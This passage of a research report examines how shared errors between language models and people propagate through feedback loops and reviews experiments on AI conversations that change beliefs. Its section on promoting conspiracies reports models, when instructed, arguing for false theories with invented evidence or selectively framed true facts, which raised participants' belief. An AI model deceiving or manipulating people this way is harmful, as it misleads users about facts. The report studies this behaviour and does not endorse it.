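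A model's architecture, or internal design, seems to affect shared mistakes less than one might expect. In Kim and colleagues' larger collection, sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by about 7, but models that shared neither still agreed far more than they would by chance. Goel and colleagues found that even using Mamba, an architecture quite unlike that of most language models, may not make errors much more diverse.

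The evidence is poor that strong models share errors simply because only the hard questions are left for them to get wrong. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. When Hossain and colleagues allowed for difficulty, as measured by weaker models' errors, the correlation among leading models on their main test did not fall. However, this measure may miss some of the difficulty, because a question that is easy for a weak model may still mislead a strong one.

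### What agreement between models is worth

Models can fail on the same question without giving the same answer. If three students each slip somewhere in a long calculation, they will probably get three different totals, so no wrong total will have more support than a fourth student's correct one. If all three forget to convert minutes to hours, they will agree on the same wrong total. Liu (2026) argues in *LLMs as a Jury* that agreement between different models is a strong sign of correctness when models that make mistakes tend to give different wrong answers.

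Liu had four models from different developers solve each problem once without seeing one another's work. Their errors correlated at 0.47, compared with 0.68 for repeated answers from a single model. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, all four gave the same answer 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the most common answer was right only 37% of the time, but unanimous answers were right 77% of the time. The published percentages imply that only about 26 answers in that set were unanimous, of which 6 were wrong. Some of these shared errors came from following conventions, such as giving a result in the usual textbook unit when the question required another, which a human student could easily do too.

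Liu also derives a floor, the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. No amount of attention to agreement can catch these errors. The derivation assumes that questions vary in difficulty and that each has one especially tempting wrong answer. With n models of average accuracy a and error correlation r, and with q as the chance that a model that errs gives the tempting answer:

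floor = qⁿ × Π [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), for j from 0 to n − 1, where k = 1/r − 1

The product (Π) is the chance that all the models are wrong, and qⁿ is the chance that they then all give the tempting answer. With r = 0.5 and q = 0.7, four models that are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong on 12% of questions and all give the same wrong answer on 3%. If their errors were independent, these figures would be 0.8% and 0.2%. Liu measured floors of 0.4% for the 500 mathematics problems, 3% for the science questions and 14% for a broad test of knowledge, all close to the formula's predictions. The same model of errors was less accurate at predicting how often the most common answer would be right on the hardest mathematics, overestimating this by up to 10 percentage points.

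A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so q is 1 and models that get it wrong always give the same answer. Agreement is therefore least informative for beliefs like the one about knuckles. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on such questions. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, under Liu's assumptions it is right only about 84% of the time, slightly more often than a single model. Someone who treats the three answers as independent evidence will be too confident in them.

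Choosing models that differ can help, but variety alone isn't enough. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in a group of forecasters because its forecasts differed most from the rest, even though two other models were more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, however, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% when only GPT, Claude and Grok voted.

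A better method is to use questions with known answers to learn which models to trust. In Nee and colleagues' data, at least one of the seven models was right on 99.8% of questions, but a simple vote scored 88.6%, below the best single model's 95.3%. Weighting each model by its accuracy on other questions in the same subject, whose answers were known, raised the score to 96.2%.

### Do models exaggerate people's biases?

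Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models typically show the biases they share with people more strongly than people do. They cite research in which models showed larger cognitive biases than people when making moral decisions. In other research they cite, models that spoke well of African Americans when asked directly still matched speakers of African American English with lower-status jobs. Marin-Llobet and colleagues think that training on human preferences teaches models to give unbiased answers to direct questions but leaves the bias in their decisions. They add that many of these biases have grown from one generation of models to the next.

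One reason to expect models to exaggerate people's mistakes somewhat is that, at a low temperature, a model repeats a majority's mistake more often than the people it learned from make it. Training on people's judgements can also enlarge a small bias, as it did for an image classifier in an experiment discussed later.

The general claim is less secure. The commentary by Marin-Llobet and colleagues presents no new data and doesn't discuss studies in which models were less biased than people. Much of its evidence concerns social prejudice, which may not behave like a factual misconception. The commentary also discloses that Lehr owns part of a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models.

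Spiro's five categories provide a small test of whether models exaggerate human biases on factual questions, with mixed results. On questions resolved before ChatGPT, the models' bias matched the community's on technology, was about the same on geopolitics (7 points each), and was somewhat larger on society (17 points against 13). On economics and health, the models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 8 and 12 points. Those errors are hard to explain as exaggerations of a human bias, because the community had almost no bias on these questions. But Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the models may have learned the errors from other people's writing in their training data.

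## Does repeated feedback move beliefs towards the truth or fix an error in place?

A misconception that people and models share can go round the belief loop many times. Tracking it experimentally through several generations of models would take years, so much of what we know about the long run comes from mathematics. Two theories describe different dangers. Acemoglu and colleagues theorize that feedback changes whose knowledge counts, while Qiu and colleagues theorize that it can make people far too sure of what they already believe.

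### What people can learn by averaging

The first theory builds on an older one about people alone. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple way in which a group might come to agree. Everyone starts with an estimate of the same quantity. In each round, each person adopts a weighted average of the estimates held by the people they listen to, who may include themselves:

p_i(t+1) = Σ T_ij × p_j(t)

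Here p_i(t) is person i's belief in round t, and T_ij is the share of attention that person i gives to person j. If everyone pays attention to everyone else, directly or through others, beliefs normally settle on a single value, called the consensus. The consensus is a weighted average of people's initial beliefs, and a person's influence is their weight in that average.

People who behave like this are naive because they don't allow for hearing the same information several times. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) asked when such people still learn the truth. They assumed that each person's first estimate is the truth plus an independent random error. As the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero.

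Suppose a thousand parents are estimating the chance that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. Each gives 10% of their attention to the same health blogger and divides the rest equally among the parents. The blogger gives half of her attention to her own current belief and half to the parents. Her first estimate then has one sixth of the weight in the consensus, so if it was 30 percentage points too high, the consensus ends up about 5 points too high. Having a million parents would not reduce this error. Golub and Jackson prove more generally that a small group prevents learning if everyone keeps giving it, even indirectly, more than a negligible share of attention.

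An AI model that everyone consults is in the blogger's position, except that it may have no first-hand knowledge, in which case the errors it spreads come from other people.

### Adding an AI model to the network

Acemoglu and colleagues add an aggregator to DeGroot's network. It learns from people's beliefs and gives everyone the same answer, a(t), which they combine with what they hear from each other:

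a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × Σ α_i × p_i(t)

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) × Σ T_ij × p_j(t) + β_i × a(t)

In the first equation, α_i is person i's share of the training data, and ρ is the aggregator's persistence, the fraction of its old answer it keeps each round, so a low ρ means fast updating. In the second, β_i is person i's reliance on the aggregator. The aggregator's first answer comes from the beliefs people held before they talked to anyone. The learning gap is the distance between the final consensus and the plain average of everyone's first observations.

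Now suppose the population has three people in a majority group for every one in a minority, and any two people are seven times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. This ratio is called homophily. Someone in the majority then gives only 1/22 of their attention to the minority, while someone in the minority gives 3/10 of theirs to the majority. When people only talk to each other, the majority has 87% of the weight in the consensus, although its members made only 75% of the observations.

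Suppose everyone gives the aggregator a weight of 0.3 and its persistence is 0.5. If its training data represent the population, the majority's weight falls to 0.80 and the learning gap shrinks by more than half. If 95% of the data come from the majority, the weight rises to 0.92. With these settings, the training mix determines about 60% of the majority's weight and the network about 40%. For that weight to be exactly 0.75, the majority would have to supply 67% of the data, which is less than its share of the population, to offset its extra weight in conversation.

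How much these distortions matter depends on how much the groups' evidence differs. If the majority's observations suggest a 20% risk of arthritis and the minority's suggest 40%, the best estimate is 25%. The network alone reaches 22.6%, the representative aggregator raises this to 24.1%, and the aggregator trained mostly on the majority lowers it to 21.7%. The theory assumes that each person's error is independent and averages zero. Two large groups would then have almost identical averages, so reweighting them would change almost nothing. The theory therefore matters most for small groups, or for large ones whose members have seen systematically different evidence.

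### Why fast updating can do harm

A developer can't know exactly how segregated people are (their homophily) or how much each group relies on the aggregator. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether a single training mix could beat the outcome without AI across a range of homophily and at every level of reliance. They prove that a range of mixes can if ρ is above a threshold, which is at least 0.5, but that essentially none can if ρ is below it.

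The two-group example shows why a single mix of training data can fail. If the minority uses the aggregator and the majority hardly does, the aggregator passes the majority's views to the minority but few of the minority's views to the majority. With representative data, a reliance of 0.01 in the majority and 0.5 in the minority gives the majority a weight of 0.89, slightly worse than having no aggregator. When the majority ignores the aggregator, it helps only if the majority supplies less than 59% of the training data. But when the majority relies on it almost completely and the minority ignores it, the majority has to supply more than 66%, or the consensus moves too far towards the minority. No share meets both conditions when persistence is 0.5, but any share between about 65% and 71% works in both cases when persistence is 0.8.

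For this example, the theory's formulas give a threshold of about 0.68 if the developer knows that homophily is 7. If homophily could be anywhere from 7 to 61, the threshold is about 0.98, so the aggregator could move only about 2% of the way towards current beliefs each round. This is a very demanding test because it includes societies where contact between groups is extremely rare and one group ignores the aggregator. An aggregator that fails it may still help in most realistic cases.

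Slow updating helps because the aggregator keeps repeating what people believed before they influenced each other. With representative data and a reliance of 0.3 in both groups, the majority's weight is 0.81 at a persistence of 0.1 and 0.77 at 0.9. As persistence approaches 1, the weight approaches 0.75, the majority's share of the training data. The aggregator only has this benefit if it learned from those early beliefs. A new model trained on text that earlier models have already influenced would not have the same advantage, however slowly it updated.

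### Whose beliefs the aggregator learns from

When both groups rely on the aggregator equally, training it on data weighted heavily enough towards the majority always does harm, and more segregation makes the harm worse. If the majority outnumbers the minority 3:1, this happens once the majority supplies more than 90% of the training data.

Tilting the data towards the minority has less predictable effects. The table shows the results when the majority supplies only 40% of the data, reliance is 0.1 and persistence is 0.5. The best weight for the majority is still 0.75.

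| Homophily | Majority's weight without the aggregator | With the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

At a homophily of 1.2, people already mix well, so the aggregator's tilt towards the minority has little to correct. At 7, the tilt roughly cancels the majority's advantage. At 50, the groups hardly talk to each other, so the aggregator becomes the main channel between them and its tilt dominates the result. A developer who deliberately gives extra weight to an under-represented group could therefore improve the consensus in one society and damage it in another.

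### One aggregator or several

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global aggregator with local ones that each cover one topic. In this version there are two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. Each local aggregator learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. The global aggregator uses the same training mix for both topics.

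They prove that local aggregators always improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator, and that replacing them with a global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. In the theory, people who know a topic start with a belief of 1, which is correct, and the others start at 0. The next table again uses the 3:1 majority, with a homophily of 7 and a persistence of 0.5. Reliance on the global aggregator is 0.3, and reliance on each local aggregator is 0.3 in the group that knows the topic and 0.1 in the other group.

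| System | Learning gap on the majority's topic | Learning gap on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| One global aggregator, representative data | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.06 | 0.51 |

The proof compares the sums of the rows. A global aggregator's two gaps always add up to 1, because the minority gets whatever weight the majority doesn't. The local aggregators' gaps add up to less than 1, so the global aggregator must have a larger gap than the local aggregators in at least one case.

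Part of the local aggregators' advantage comes from assuming that someone has already worked out who knows what, and that people who know nothing about a topic pull the consensus towards zero instead of saying they don't know. A language model also doesn't have to use the same mix for every subject. One large model may behave like many local aggregators on subjects where experts write most of the text, but it would behave more like the global one on knuckles, where experts probably don't.

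### Double counting

In the theory of Qiu and colleagues, people keep collecting evidence, which should correct early mistakes, but double counting can weaken that correction. Suppose a woman weighs a parcel four times on an unreliable scale, gets an average of 10.5 kg, and tells a model that has no other information about the parcel. The model repeats 10.5 kg with the same confidence. She mistakes this for four weighings by somebody else, adds her own four, and treats the figure as resting on eight. She tells the model, which repeats the figure with the confidence of eight weighings, and she adds her four again to get twelve. After four exchanges she has reached twenty. If four new weighings then average 9.5 kg, she should settle on 10.0 kg, but because she counts the old figure as twenty weighings, she moves only to 10.3 kg.

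Qiu and colleagues extend this to a group of N agents, one of which is an AI and the rest people. In each round, every agent takes a new measurement of the same quantity, with random error. People talk only to the AI. Each agent's confidence follows the rule

q_i(t+1) = p_i(t+1) + Σ w_ij × q_j(t)

Here p_i is the confidence that agent i's own measurements justify, q_i is the confidence it reports, and w_ij is its trust in agent j. A trust of 1 means counting all of the other agent's reported confidence, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. Each agent's belief is an average of its own measurements and the beliefs it hears, weighted by these amounts of confidence. The people wrongly treat the AI's answer as independent of what they told it.

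Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. When one person reports some confidence, the AI counts a fraction λ₁ of it and passes it on to N − 1 people, who each count a fraction λ₂ of that. After one trip round the loop, the original confidence has therefore been multiplied, across the group, by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echoes fade. If it is above 1, each echo is larger than the last. With 101 agents and a mutual trust of 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and everyone's belief converges to the truth. With a mutual trust of 0.11, it is 1.21, and the group locks in a false value even though new measurements keep arriving. (The printed theorem refers to the average of an agent's own measurements, which always approaches the truth. The proof concerns the belief an agent forms by combining these with what it hears.)

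In the equations, behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold. After 100 rounds, the group has taken about 10,000 measurements. At a trust of 0.09, each person reports the confidence that about 500 measurements would justify, which is too cautious. At 0.11, each person reports the confidence that roughly 800,000 would justify, and their own 100 measurements contribute almost nothing to it.

### How wrong is the locked-in belief?

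In this theorem, a value is false if it differs at all from the truth. The same equations imply that with 101 agents and a trust of 0.11, the final belief typically misses the truth by only 2–3% of the typical error of a single measurement. If one weighing is usually off by about 1 kg, the group would settle permanently on a figure about 25 grams out. The error is this small because the AI has pooled measurements from a hundred people over many rounds before confidence grows too high, so their random errors have largely cancelled.

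Lock-in does more damage when the early evidence is biased. Suppose a wrong label makes everyone's measurements 3 kg too high until somebody removes it after five rounds. At a trust of 0.09, the label's effect on beliefs has shrunk to about 0.16 kg after 100 rounds and continues to fade. At 0.11, the first five rounds permanently keep 38% of the total weight in people's beliefs, which remain about 1.1 kg too high. A medical claim based on a few flawed early studies could persist in the same way after better studies appear.

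Qiu and colleagues call their threshold a fairly weak condition, since with 101 agents a mutual trust just above 0.1 is enough. With a million users, a trust just above 0.001 is enough. But they also note that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows, and an AI trained on many people may do the same. If its trust in each person is 1/(N − 1), as in a simple average, the number of people cancels out of the product. The echoes then grow only if λ₂ is above 1, meaning that people trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. That is a much stronger condition, though it may hold for some users on some subjects.

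Lock-in also lasts only while trust stays high enough. Qiu and colleagues prove that it still occurs when trust varies slowly, as long as the loop stays above the threshold. But if trust falls from 0.11 to 0.09 after 100 rounds, their equations imply that the excess confidence shrinks by about 10% a round and new measurements regain their effect. A scandal about an AI's errors could therefore free a group from a false belief if it lowered people's trust enough.

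### Simulated people and real conversations

To see whether something similar happens in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and gave its own, and then the people updated theirs. Another model rated every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, for example, the average rating rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

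The set-up made some of this likely. The instructions described the authority to the simulated people as an expert, set how much they trusted it, and required them to take a clear stance without calling the issue complex. The authority had to choose one of the group's existing opinions, which removes variety by itself. Because one language model played every part, the group may have moved towards that model's own opinions. The topics were largely matters of judgement and the group received no new evidence, so the simulations can't show that a group would resist evidence against a false belief.

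Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over roughly a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted people's messages as more diverse when the concepts in them were further apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

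If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. On the main measure, it fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. Diversity should also start to fall faster when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could test, although one of these results depended on the measure of diversity. They then followed the heaviest 1% of users, allowing for language, conversation length and other differences. All six versions of this analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

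These results are weak evidence for a loop. Comparing trends before and after an update assumes that other influences change smoothly, and Qiu and colleagues accept that they do not know why the drops occurred. People may have divided their tasks differently between the two models, and a new version can differ in style and ability as well as in its training data. Among light users, diversity rose with use, perhaps because those who found the models less useful gave up. The main limitation is that the study measured the variety of what people wrote about, which can fall even as their beliefs become more accurate. For example, a group that abandons ten myths about arthritis for one correct account becomes less diverse. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized trials, such as one using a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers, to separate the effect of feedback from other causes.

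### What each theory leaves out

In the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, nobody learns anything new after the first round, so feedback can only change how much weight each original observation gets. If everyone's initial belief about knuckles is 20 points too high, the consensus will be too, with or without an aggregator, whatever the aggregator's training mix and however slowly it updates. Qiu and colleagues instead assume that people keep making new, unbiased measurements however much they trust the AI, so a shared early mistake can wear off, but only below the threshold. It is doubtful that people would keep measuring if consulting the AI is easier than finding out for themselves.

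The two theories also differ on confidence. In DeGroot's theory, people divide their attention in fixed shares that always add up to 1, so they may hear the same thing many times without becoming harder to persuade. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, confidence accumulates, which is why a small increase in trust can make new evidence useless. Real people probably fall somewhere between the two, since hearing a claim repeatedly may make them surer of it, but few become 1,000 times surer.

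People could try to discount echoes by subtracting their own contribution from what the AI tells them. In Qiu and colleagues' network this would hardly help, because the AI would still return everyone else's echoes. With 101 agents and a trust of 0.11, the product would fall only from 1.21 to 1.20. The AI could do far more by subtracting its own earlier influence from what people tell it and learning only from their measurements, which would break the loop for everyone at once. Developers can't do this precisely, because people who post about knuckles rarely say whether they got the idea from a doctor, a parent or a chatbot.

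Passing on evidence as well as conclusions would make echoes easier to recognize. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) cites work showing that even perfectly rational people who exchange only their beliefs can agree on a less accurate answer than if they had shared their observations. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which people choose between two options one after another, each with a private clue that is right, say, 60% of the time. If they can see all the earlier clues, the group eventually settles on the right option. If they see only the earlier choices, two matching choices can be enough to make everyone who follows ignore their own clue. Under these rules, the group then settles on the wrong option about 37% of the time, compared with 40% for one person acting alone.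 Such a group is still easier to correct than one above Qiu and colleagues' threshold. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that its members only slightly favour the popular option, so a little new public information can change their minds.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, slower updating can make a consensus more accurate by preserving people's first beliefs. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, it would delay lock-in and let people collect more evidence first, but the group would lock in eventually if each round of feedback still multiplied confidence by 1.21. Both theories assume that the truth never changes, so they leave out the main drawback of a model that updates slowly. A model that preserves last year's independent judgements is useful for a question whose answer hasn't changed, such as the one about knuckles, but it could mislead people about a medicine that regulators withdrew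 last month.

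## Do people who consult a model end up with more accurate beliefs?

The theories of repeated feedback assume that people give a model's answers some weight. Experiments can measure that weight by recording what people believe before and after they consult a model. In the experiments so far, people often give the answers a lot of weight, and often give false answers about as much as true ones.

### A small loop in the laboratory

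Most experiments cover only the step from model to person. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, also covered the earlier step, from person to model. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers knew the right answers because they had made the faces by blending sad and happy expressions. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants judged 53% of all the arrays to be more sad.

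Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It labeled 65% of new arrays as sad, increasing the bias from 3 percentage points to 15.

Finally, 50 new people judged arrays, at first on their own. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change theirs. They did so in 33% of the cases where the classifier disagreed. They also learned the classifier's bias, which affected their first answers, before they had seen its answer for that array. They had called 50% of arrays sad when working alone. With the classifier, their first answer was "sad" for 56% of arrays on average, rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

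### Why the classifier exaggerated the bias

Suppose people guessed, and 53% of their answers happened to be "sad". The pictures wouldn't help a classifier predict these answers, so it would do best by predicting "sad" every time, which would match 53% of them instead of 50%. Similarly, a language model at a temperature near zero gives the most likely answer almost every time, even if that answer is only slightly more likely than the alternative. If people's answers were nearly all correct, the classifier could use the pictures to predict them well, and predicting "sad" every time would do poorly.

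Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the classifier on four sets of answers.

| Training answers | Correct answers | Bias in the answers | Classifier's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

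The last classifier labeled every array sad. A small bias stayed the same size when the answers were accurate, but the same bias grew when they were noisy. Random mistakes cancel in an average, but a model that has to pick one answer may rely more on a bias people share when their answers are otherwise hard to predict.

### Human advisers and accurate algorithms

People did not exaggerate the bias in this way. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people the first group's answers instead of training a classifier on them. These people then called 55% of new arrays sad, which was not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 people saw the second group's answers in place of the classifier's. When they disagreed with an answer they were shown, they changed their own only 11% of the time. In their first answers, they called 51% of arrays sad, the same as when they worked alone.

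The human advisers were less biased than the classifier, which explains part of the difference. The rest comes from whether participants believed the answers came from a person or an AI. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's, participants changed their own answers in 17% of disagreements. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, that share was 32%. By the last block, both groups called about 55% of arrays sad, compared with 61% among participants who knew they were seeing the classifier's answers.

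The same willingness to learn from an algorithm can make people more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going right, and worked in turn with three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors as large as the second one's but wasn't biased in either direction. People again answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. With the correct algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their average estimate went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. The algorithm with random errors had no clear effect on either measure. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the correct algorithm cut the average error by 3.6 points and the biased one produced a bias of 5 points.

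Participants thought the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had changed their judgements by about the same amount relative to where they started. People who have picked up a bias from a model may therefore not realise it.

Participants in these experiments saw an array of faces for half a second, which left little time for reasoning, and they could not ask the algorithm to justify its answer. People usually have reasons for their beliefs about medicine or politics, and a language model can discuss those reasons with them.

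### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The best-known experiments of this kind began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group talked with the model about something else. Belief, rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another, or about a fifth of its starting level. In the first experiment, the researchers asked again after ten days and two months, and belief had not recovered.

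These figures come from the original analysis, which had errors. *Science* issued an expression of concern after the researchers found they had screened participants inconsistently, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a lasting drop of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

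The conversations seem to work by supplying evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) cites a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. If so, the effect should be weaker when little evidence exists, as in the days after a shocking event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about 7 points more than in a control group, roughly half the effect of the 2024 study.

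The conversation still lowered belief by about 6 points more than a fact sheet listing what was known. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and argument than it had with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked people what evidence would change their minds and pointed them to credible sources.

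### The same method can spread false beliefs

In all of these conversations, the researchers had told the model to argue against the conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested what happens when a model argues for one. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on the same scale. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to invent evidence either way. An automated fact-check later rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

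The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. When told to argue for the theory, it did so in 97% of conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

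Large changes in belief were more often toward the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points toward disbelief, while 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far toward belief. But in both experiments, people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, and they thought the two versions of the model were about equally unbiased. People had no way to check the model's fluent claims during the conversation, and Costello and colleagues conclude that this kind of persuasion works with anything that looks like a fact.

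In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but arguing for them raised it by only 4.6 points. The share of false claims in the arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for a theory, it did not make the case at all, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

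The instruction did not remove the danger entirely. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, mostly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. For example, a model arguing that cracking knuckles causes arthritis could truthfully say that cracking makes a popping noise in the joint, that arthritis damages joints and that a 1990 study linked the habit with swollen hands. Checking each claim separately would miss the problem, because the claims are misleading only in combination.

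The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which had their developers' usual safeguards and were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
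| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

When told to argue for the theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, so the people it was meant to mislead ended up better informed. The other three models raised belief by more than the older GPT-4o had, and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when the researchers told them to argue against the theory. Among these three, the model that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most, which again suggests that an argument can mislead without many false claims. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can build a model that strongly favours the truth, but most of the leading models tested did not behave this way.

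### What people pass on

People's private beliefs affect later models only if they write something down. In the fourth experiment, participants therefore wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody published anything.

After a model had argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Models that argued for the theory were far less effective. The share who would post in support rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and by 4 points with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, it fell by 21 points. Even people whose beliefs had not moved towards the model's side showed the same pattern.

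Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, the text that people contribute to the loop may be more accurate than their beliefs. But conspiracy theories may be a special case. People risk ridicule if they post that the moon landing was faked, but very little if they post that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so this caution would do less to keep ordinary misconceptions out of training text.

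### What lasts

The 2024 study found that corrections can last for at least two months. Nobody knows whether false beliefs from a conversation last as long, because the researchers in the 2026 experiments corrected them within minutes. They told participants that the model might have lied, then had GPT-4o go through the false claims one by one in a new conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below where it had started. These conditions were close to ideal, since someone misled by a chatbot at home gets no such warning and may have repeated the claim to others before coming across a correction.

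Even when a model lastingly corrects one belief, the person may not get better at recognizing other falsehoods. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people in the United States and Britain over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether pictures with news headlines were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help, but accuracy on the new items judged alone was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

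The study suggests that three sessions of correct answers did not teach people to find the answers themselves, but it is too weak to show that the chatbot damaged their judgement. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there could have been no change. People also seem to have partly recovered between sessions, which would fit tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot. The study had no comparison group that did the task for a month without the chatbot.

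How the chatbot helped may matter. People whose conversations contained more guiding questions did better on fake items before getting help, and those whose chatbot tended to give away the answer at the start did worse. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, and more capable participants may have had different conversations.

The evidence is also mixed on whether a correction carries over to new events. Two months after the Trump shooting, police found a gunman on Trump's property, and Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked some of their earlier participants about it. Those who had discussed the first attack with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. But in the Kirk experiment, talking with the model had no detectable effect on what people believed about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later, though it slightly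 lowered their general belief in conspiracy theories.

### Who changes their mind

In the four experiments of 2026, trust in AI was one of the best predictors of who would change their mind. People who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further toward the position the model argued for, so trust helps people only if the model is right. Frequent users of AI shifted less, more educated people were slightly harder to persuade, and political views and age made no reliable difference.

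In the 2024 study, people who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world changed their minds less than others, but their belief in it still fell by about 6 points more than in the control group.

A brief verdict gives people less reason to abandon a belief than a conversation about their own arguments does. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) showed Americans a false claim that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low, followed by a correction, supposedly from an AI fact-checker, saying that gun ownership had not changed. Supporters of gun control still believed the claim more than opponents did.

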